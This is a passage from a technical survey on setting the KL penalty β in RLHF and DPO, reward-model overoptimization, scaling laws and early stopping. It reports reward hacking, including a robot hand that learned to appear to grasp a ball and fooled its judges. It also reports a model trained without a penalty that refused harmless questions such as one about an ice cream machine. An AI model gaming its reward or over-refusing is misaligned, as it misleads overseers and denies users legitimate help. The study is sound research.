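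Meta built safety into the reward by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score whenever a prompt was tagged as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses flagged at that threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55 per cent of the unsafe responses. Touvron and colleagues report no comparable figures for β, and they do not connect it to the safety ratings that human evaluators gave major versions of the models.

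Other developers used similar coefficients. *HelpSteer* (2023) trained a comparison model at β = 0.005, with the same batch sizes and PPO clipping threshold as Llama 2. *Baichuan 2* (2023) started training its chat models at β = 0.2 and reduced it to 0.005 over 350 iterations.

### Why the values are not on one scale

Anthropic's KL coefficient was one-twentieth of InstructGPT's, and Llama 2's was in between. The Anthropic and InstructGPT coefficients are roughly comparable because, in both reward models, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a person will prefer one to the other, as it was in the reward model for summaries. Llama 2's rewards are in a different unit because Meta whitened the scores, which normally means shifting and rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1, to balance them against the KL penalty. The table shows the penalty each system would apply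 to a divergence of 20 nats.

| Work | β | Unit of reward | Cost of 20 nats | Equivalent preference for the better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | log-odds | 1.0 | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | log-odds | 0.4 | 60% |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | log-odds | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| Touvron and colleagues, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | standard deviations | 0.2 | depends on the spread of scores |
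| Touvron and colleagues, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | standard deviations | 0.1 | depends on the spread of scores |

If Llama 2's scores had a standard deviation of 2 before whitening, its coefficient of 0.01 would have the same effect as InstructGPT's 0.02. If the standard deviation were 0.5, it would have the same effect as 0.005. The published coefficients therefore don't show which system had the stronger penalty.

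Even the values in log-odds are only roughly comparable. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions became less reliable at high scores, where a trained policy's answers end up. Response length also differs between the systems, so the divergence per token does too.

Some papers also write the objective differently. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β. Dividing through by 1 − β gives the usual form with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). A β of 0.05 in that paper is therefore close to the equivalent coefficient in the usual form, about 0.053, but a β of 0.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.

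*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data with a fixed KL coefficient of 0.001, the value Anthropic used in 2022, but takes its rewards from Skywork, an unrelated model. That coefficient gave a weak penalty in Anthropic's work, but the penalty could be stronger or weaker here, depending on how widely Skywork's scores are spread.

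### A larger reward model and a smaller β

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied β and the reward model together. The paper mainly compares PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has its own β but trains on preference data without a separate reward model. They started the PPO runs from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and used reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same preference data. In pilot experiments, they tried KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05.

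With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped considerably at smaller values of β, so they used 0.05. The 70-billion-parameter reward model was more robust and did better at a smaller β, so they used 0.0325. They think this is because larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, which agrees with Anthropic's finding.

The scale of the rewards could also have contributed. Ivison and colleagues did not normalize rewards, and they note that reward models can have very different output ranges, although they found their PPO runs robust to this. If the larger reward model's scores had 65 per cent of the smaller one's spread, coefficients of 0.0325 and 0.05 would represent the same trade-off between reward and drift. Comparing the runs at equal divergence instead of equal β would help to show whether the larger reward model is better or just scaled differently.

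The best β also depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges which of two answers is better, the win rate was highest at the lowest coefficient shown. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell as β decreased. Ivison and colleagues point out that the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder for them produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher. A team that tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen a weak penalty and missed the drop in GSM8K accuracy.

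They judged overall performance by averaging 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories. One category was truthfulness, measured with TruthfulQA. Another was safety, measured with ToxiGen, which tests for toxic output, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Both counted directly in the comparison of coefficients, whereas in the earlier sweeps they could affect the result only through a general rating. Each category had only a sixth of the weight, so a coefficient that lowered safety by six points and raised instruction following by seven would have scored higher overall, with the other categories unchanged.

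Tülu 2's safety score had little room to improve. It was 91.8 before PPO and remained 91.8 after PPO training with the smaller reward model on the best preference dataset, while the truthfulness score rose from 56.6 to 71.5.

### A reward peak at 0.2 and refusals at zero

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler alternative to PPO. To tune a PPO baseline, they varied β from 0 to 0.4 and measured the reward at the end of training with a reward model they had not used to train the policy. The average reward was −2.86 at β = 0, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4.

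In theory, weakening the penalty should not reduce the reward. Mukobi and colleagues explain that training became unstable at low coefficients, so the policy never reached the high-reward answers that a small β permits. The sweep also somewhat favoured 0.2, because they kept every other setting from their best PPO run, which had used 0.2. With a different learning rate, the reward might have peaked at another coefficient. They chose the value for its reward and did not separately consider scores for harmlessness or truthfulness.

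SuperHF generates 16 answers to a prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on it. Its KL penalty averages over the reference model's text rather than the policy's, so its default coefficient of 0.23 is not comparable with the baseline's 0.2. The team varied this coefficient from 0 to 0.5. With no penalty, SuperHF reached the highest reward, but its answers to different prompts became nearly identical. At 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the answers were almost as varied as the original model's.

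One model trained without the penalty learned to give nearly the same refusal to almost every prompt designed to elicit harmful replies, and to some ordinary questions. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards, and then repeated itself. A developer who chose β by counting harmful replies might have picked this model, and would also have to test whether it answers harmless questions to know to reject it.

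Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate SuperHF models trained with different KL coefficients for harmful bias, avoiding the question, irrelevance and reward hacking. The average rating was good across a wide range of coefficients and worse at the extremes. The uncertainty was large, and no value, including 0.23, was clearly best.

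## Direct preference optimization, where β is set but divergence is not measured

In PPO, the policy generates new responses throughout training, so the training code can estimate the policy's divergence from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on a fixed set of response pairs that a person or another model has already judged. It takes much less compute because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling. Its β comes from the same KL-penalized objective, but without new responses, the training code can't estimate the divergence or hold it at a chosen level.

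### The policy as its own reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

A reward model of InstructGPT's kind predicts that a person will prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The normalizing sum Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. DPO therefore uses β times the policy's log-ratio as the reward, and adjusts the policy until these rewards predict the recorded preferences. The loss for one pair is

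$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}.$$

The margin m is the number of nats by which training has shifted the log-odds toward the preferred response. It starts at zero. Each update pushes ln π(y_w) up and ln π(y_l) down with a weight of βσ(−βm). The table gives the loss and this weight for one pair at three margins.

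| Margin (nats) | Loss at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.045 | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

In direct preference optimization, β = 0.5 at first pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart harder than β = 0.1 does, but it pushes less once their log-probability gap has grown about 5 nats beyond the reference model's. At 20 nats, β = 0.5 has almost no effect on the pair, while β = 0.1 is still widening the gap. This is why a larger β usually keeps a fully trained model closer to the reference.

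### Why β does not fix the divergence

If many people judged the same pair and 73 per cent chose the same response, the loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. But preference datasets usually record only one verdict per pair, and with a single verdict the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever β is. The final margin therefore also depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the other pairs in the dataset.

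Even a known margin would not determine the divergence, because the margin involves only two responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a reference model that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The dataset contains only a preference for B over A. One policy that fits this preference has probabilities of 0.28, 0.42 and 0.30. Another has 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. Both double the reference model's odds of B over A, so they have the same DPO loss at every β, but their divergences from the reference are 0.04 and 0.97 nats.

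PPO would sample C often under the second policy and penalize it, but DPO would not penalize it, even if C is a harmful reply that nobody thought to include in the dataset.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove that for some datasets, such as ones with conflicting preferences, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while putting probability on responses outside the data. They also trained a small network on a toy task with a single preference pair, using DPO and two related methods. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and the pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

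### Where the values came from

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts, and wrote that they "did not meaningfully tune" β. They measured divergence in one experiment, in which models wrote positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 and PPO at target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. DPO achieved more reward at every divergence. They used this experiment to compare the algorithms and did not cite it as the reason for choosing 0.1 or 0.5. For dialogue, they trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful.

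Some later teams kept the default β, and others ran sweeps. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) uses 0.1 because the original work did. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) settles on 0.05 because lower values scored higher but varied more between runs. *SP^2DPO* (2026) tests its DPO baseline at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and picks the value with the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. That value was 0.1 for two models and 0.3 for the other two.

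*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) varied β and the learning rate together on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points. DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning was only 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model worse than before DPO.

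With their main preference dataset, the best β at every model size was 0.01, the lowest value they tried. They chose it by the average score on 11 benchmarks of chat quality, knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. None of the benchmarks tests for harmful replies.

When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a second preference dataset, the combination that had been best on the first was the worst of nine for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The loss on held-out pairs was also a poor guide, since the combination with the lowest loss scored, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks.

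### Why length-normalized variants use larger numbers

Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens before multiplying by β, so the margin is in nats per token instead of nats per response. If both responses have 250 tokens, the normalized margin is 1/250 of the ordinary one, and β must be 250 times larger to give the same loss (2.5 instead of 0.01, for example). Im and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO and from 0.3 to 3.0 for length-normalized methods.

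SimPO, another length-normalized method, also drops the reference model. Its reward is β times the policy's average log-probability per token, so its β doesn't penalize departure from any earlier model. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, SimPO's performance collapsed after three epochs (passes through the data) at β = 0.1, and the final runs used SimPO's original value of 2.5 for one epoch. The best β depends on the dataset. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* reports that SimPO did better at lower β, probably because the training responses in its experiments differed in average length from those in the original SimPO work.

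*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, tried ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO. It adopted length-normalized DPO because only that method improved on the starting model overall, and then tuned that method's settings further.

### Changing β by batch or by pair

Wu, Xie and colleagues found in *β-DPO* (2024) that the best β depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ. In Anthropic's dialogue data, where the two are often similar in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 per cent. When they replaced the rejected responses with the output of a small fine-tuned model, which made the two responses easier to tell apart, raising β helped.

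Their method, β-DPO, sets a new β for each batch:

$$\beta_{\rm batch}=\beta_0\,[\,1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\,].$$

Here M̄ is the batch's average margin multiplied by β₀, M₀ is a running average of M̄, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose M̄ is 0.4 above M₀ gets a β of 0.12. The method also reduces the influence of outliers by favouring pairs with typical margins. Setting β separately for each pair by the same rule made training unstable. Wu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones, and reported improvements of more than 10 per cent on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

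*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, a different way to set β for each pair. The method estimates how the policy would behave at a slightly lower value, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly higher one, β/(1 − ε). Training extra models would take too much compute, so it approximates them from outputs already computed. It exaggerates the policy's difference from the reference model to imitate a lower β, and shrinks that difference to imitate a higher one.

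If the log-odds of the preferred response increase steadily as β falls, ε-DPO uses the lower value for that pair. If they increase steadily as β rises, it uses the higher value. Otherwise it keeps the current β. The average of these values over the batch becomes the new β. Lee and colleagues started β at 0.01, the best DPO value from the earlier SimPO experiments. With their ε of 0.01, β changes by at most about 1 per cent per step.

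The table gives win rates in per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TR-DPO keeps β fixed but gradually blends the current policy into the reference. The figures for β-DPO and TR-DPO come from their developers' own reports.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
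| TR-DPO | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

β-DPO and ε-DPO both beat ordinary DPO, but they tend to adjust β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises it when margins are large, whereas Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with smaller margins, where the policy is less sure which response is better. The benchmark gains therefore don't establish which pairs need a larger β.

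*SP^2DPO* uses a language model's annotations of each preference pair to choose a β between 0.03 and 0.30 for that pair before training. Its results on Llama 3.1 8B are another reason for caution about varying β by pair. A fixed β of 0.1 had a length-corrected win rate of 34.80 per cent, compared with 31.75 and 32.67 per cent for two variants of the method and 32.02 per cent for random values from the same range.

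### Quality falls as divergence grows

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit, still overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three loss functions. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's, and measured KL divergence at intermediate checkpoints and after training.

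As divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often reached their best win rate after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further than the larger ones.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with (βm − 1)², which is lowest when the margin m is 1/β and penalizes larger margins. At the same β, IPO generally drifted less than DPO and was less prone to overoptimization. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

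In DPO training, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting preferences had much relation to the win rate. To find where the win rate peaks, a developer has to generate responses and have them judged, which removes part of DPO's cost advantage.

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one. Im and colleagues traced much of this fall to a few tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats. They added a penalty for changing the sum of the two responses' length-normalized probabilities. On that model, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by more than 20 per cent and general benchmark scores by more than 9 per cent, both in relative terms. The penalty does not control the probability of responses outside the pair, so it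 is not a divergence budget either.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as the probability of preferred responses fell, and got worse only after a certain point.

### Safety scores after DPO

Ivison and colleagues found that the preference data had a large effect on safety. They trained Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. The two that contained votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare models' answers, reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. With the other datasets, the score stayed between 89 and 94. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers.

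PPO trained on the first set of Arena votes scored 79.4. On the four other datasets, DPO and PPO differed by less than one point in safety score. PPO's KL penalty may have helped with the Arena data, but PPO also used a separate reward model and newly generated responses, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adds a target divergence to DPO. As in OpenAI's 2019 system, a controller adjusts β, in this case to keep a running average of the measured KL near 0.04. A second rule temporarily raises β on batches where the model is uncertain. Chai warns that a high β causes drift. If so, raising β in response to drift could make it worse. The 120-step run was short enough for this to matter, because a larger β increases the gradient while margins are small.

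Chai tuned the controller on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 of its pairs. Two language-model judges preferred the trained model to the starting model in 87 per cent of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts. When judging safety on 200 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, they preferred the starting model in 69.5 per cent of comparisons. They still judged the model trained with the controller safer than one trained with a fixed β in 83.3 per cent of comparisons. The target was already set at 0.04 for the safety test. Chai suggests using richer safety signals, or controlling several objectives at once, to close the safety gap with the starting model.

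## Early stopping on a gold reward

Developers who stop training when quality peaks don't have to choose β or a divergence in advance, but they need a gold reward, a trusted score kept out of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a gold reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, and fitted formulas that predict where it peaks.

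### A reward model in place of people

Measuring such a curve takes a very large number of judgments, which are expensive to collect from human labelers. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held out 10 per cent of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

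They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't retrain the policy, but the kept responses still diverge from its usual ones by an amount that can be calculated from n.

One prompt was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge. The highest-scoring of 100 was a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

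### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\rm bon}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\rm bon}-\beta_{\rm bon}\,d),\qquad R_{\rm RL}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\rm RL}-\beta_{\rm RL}\ln d).$$

R is zero for the initial policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. α and β are constants fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

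The team found both formulas by trial. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

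$$d=\frac{\alpha_{\rm bon}}{2\beta_{\rm bon}},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha_{\rm bon}^2}{4\beta_{\rm bon}}.$$

For RL, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

$$d=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha_{\rm RL}}{\beta_{\rm RL}}-1\Big),\qquad R=\beta_{\rm RL}\,d.$$

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). For RL, with invented constants of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.39 (54.6 nats). The table shows the gold reward that the RL formula predicts on either side of that peak.

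| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 3.7 | 1.25 | 85% |
| 27.3 | 5.2 | 1.41 | 95% |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 100% |
| 109 | 10.4 | 1.37 | 92% |
| 218 | 14.8 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a developer who stops at half or twice the best divergence loses less than a tenth of the gain. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. If β_RL is 0.22 instead of 0.20, the peak moves from 55 nats to 32. A stopping point found in one run is therefore unreliable for a run with a different reward model.

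Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because of responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the proxy score were instead the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimization would go into selecting responses with lucky noise, but the gold reward would still keep rising with the proxy score.

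### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β_RL and about the same α_RL, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score.

The size of the policy mattered much less than the team expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and thought the larger one might exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at nearly the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results, though the evidence still covers only two policy sizes.

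*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports contrary evidence. When the judge was a language model that reasoned before judging, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while two smaller policies were near their best when the record ended at about step 460. These are training steps rather than nats, so the larger policies may simply have drifted faster. Either way, a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps would have to allow for policy size.

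Retraining the reward model during the run, as OpenAI did for summaries in 2019, also moves the peak in gold reward to a larger KL. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that the fitted constants stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds then adds β_RL × d × ln k to the gold reward, and the peak moves to k times the distance, or k² times the KL. The benefit seems to be smaller in practice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round gained less than the one before.

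Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a divergence budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the data contain M comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With a budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

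$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra divergence can't raise this ceiling, because the data don't contain enough information to choose better responses. They recommend letting K grow like ln(pM), so 500 times as much data justifies only about 6 more nats. The formula doesn't give a budget by itself, since p is an idealized quantity that nobody measures.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold reward grew roughly as √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so they did not test how many nats an RL run could safely use.

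### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, but the gold reward was the same for every coefficient. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also have reached by stopping an unpenalized run early.

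On this evidence, a developer with a gold reward doesn't need β. But Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In the comments on Gao's forum post about the paper, the team said it had seen the same pattern in other environments but was less confident in it than in the paper's other results. PPO's own trust region also complicates the result because it indirectly slows drift from the initial policy. The team didn't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

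Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. With a single proxy trained on these noisy labels, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. They then trained five proxies from different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the gold reward. This fits the view that a KL penalty mostly stops the policy earlier, while a better reward lets it move further from the initial model.

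*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that estimates which responses the reward model can score reliably. The method avoided overoptimization at divergences where runs with a KL penalty had already failed. Some ways of moving away from the reference model are much safer than others, and a single measure of distance does not distinguish between them.

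The clearest evidence that a KL penalty is more than a form of early stopping comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann and colleagues trained chat models with and without the penalty and stopped every run early according to its win rate. The penalty still raised the final win rate from 12.8 to 16.9 per cent for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7 to 27.6 for a 1.5-billion one and from 44.2 to 52.8 for a 3-billion one. Part of the gain may come from having more attempts, because they searched for the best penalty strength at each size and the unpenalized runs had no such setting to tune.

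Even where the two approaches give the same gold reward, they produce different policies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalized policies have a higher proxy reward, so they must have learned something different. Two policies with equal divergence and equal gold reward could therefore differ in any behaviour that the gold reward doesn't measure, including how often they do harm.

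### Who has a gold reward?

Gao and colleagues had a perfect gold reward because they defined it themselves. Developers come closest to having one on tasks with known answers. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics using scores from a language-model judge, and the team separately checked the model's answers against the correct ones. Without any regularization, accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent at the end, even though the judge had been given the correct answers. A developer tracking accuracy would have stopped training long before then. But a developer who can check every answer could usually train on that check directly, and it would then no longer be a separate score for deciding when to stop.

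For open-ended chat, the trusted score is human preference, which is slow to collect and inconsistent. In the table above, the gold reward differs by 0.07 units between stopping at 27 and at 55 nats. If those units were log-odds of human preference, people would choose the better model's answer about 51.8 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 3,000 comparisons for one pair of checkpoints. Human raters can catch a policy that has clearly gone wrong, but finding the top of a flat curve would take too many comparisons to be practical. This hardly matters for average quality, since checkpoints near the peak are almost equally good.

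*Llama 2* describes a compromise in which Meta trained with PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The paper doesn't name the score used in these evaluations, though the choice of score matters more than the choice of prompts. If the training reward model also scored the responses to held-out prompts, the evaluations could show whether the policy's gains carried over to new prompts. They couldn't detect overoptimization, because a policy that exploits the reward model will exploit it on new prompts too.

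Meta had other checks. To save money, the team first compared candidate models at each stage using scores from its latest reward models, and asked people to rate only the major versions. It also compared its scores with those from a more general reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and the team thought this might be because it kept retraining its reward models on new human comparisons. When GPT-4 replaced Meta's reward model as the judge, Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of the time.

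A second reward model is a weaker check if it shares the first one's mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be substantially correlated, which could make their synthetic experiment a poor guide to training with real human feedback. They also leave out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. This fooled the people judging it, so a stopping rule based on their approval would have let training continue.

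### A stopping rule without a gold reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs only a bound on how wrong the proxy might be. In the problems they studied, which have a finite number of situations and actions, a policy can be written as a point η. Its coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The rule assumes that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ.

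Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. The set of possible policies has flat sides, because no action can have a probability below zero. When the policy reaches a side it has to slide along it, and its path turns away from the proxy's direction. With each further side the path turns more, and the proxy reward gained per unit of distance shrinks. Once the path is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, some reward function within the assumed error is falling. The rule is to stop at the first policy π_i for which

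$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin\theta\,\|R\|,$$

where J is the expected proxy reward and ‖R‖ is the steepest gain per unit of distance that the proxy allows. If θ is 10°, training stops when the gain falls below 17 per cent of that maximum. If θ is 30°, it stops at 50 per cent. The less the developer trusts the proxy, the earlier the stop.

For the kind of steadily flattening training path they describe, this is the best stopping point in the worst case. They tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because the proxy was usually still good enough to justify further training.

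Nobody can apply the rule directly to a language model, because there are far too many possible texts to compute η exactly. Karwowski and colleagues say that estimates from samples may take a lot of computation and be noisy. The distance in the rule is also not KL divergence, so it doesn't translate into nats. Someone must also supply θ, which they suggest estimating from the reward model's training data or a limited number of expert judgments. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Still, the rule is based on how wrong the reward might be, which none of the chat assistants' coefficients were.

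### Choosing the best checkpoint too many times

Developers can trust a gold reward only if they use it sparingly. If a team measures 50 equally good checkpoints, each with some random error, the highest score will on average be 2.2 standard errors too high. On a validation set of 584 prompts, the number Meta used for helpfulness, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 2 percentage points, so the top checkpoint would appear more than 4 points better than the rest. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints tend to share their errors, but teams increase it when they also compare learning rates, coefficients and reward models on the same prompts.

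New prompts can correct this kind of error, because the winner's luck won't repeat, but they don't help when the gold score has a consistent flaw. In the riddle about holes and water, the best-of-30,000 answer was a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, a sponge. Anyone who kept selecting on that gold score would have ended up with the wrong answer.

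*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives a larger example. It compares several pairs of training runs, using each run's best checkpoint according to a gold judge. In two settings, the runs trained with judges that gave only a verdict beat the runs trained with judges that reasoned first, by 135 and 269 Elo points, or about 69 and 82 per cent of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. A different language model then compared the outputs and agreed with the gold judge's ranking in only 42 of 80 cases, too few comparisons to settle which judge was right. In the setting with the smaller gap, 94 per cent of the stories from the gold-selected checkpoint began with the same line, which a reader would probably have noticed.

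### Rare harms

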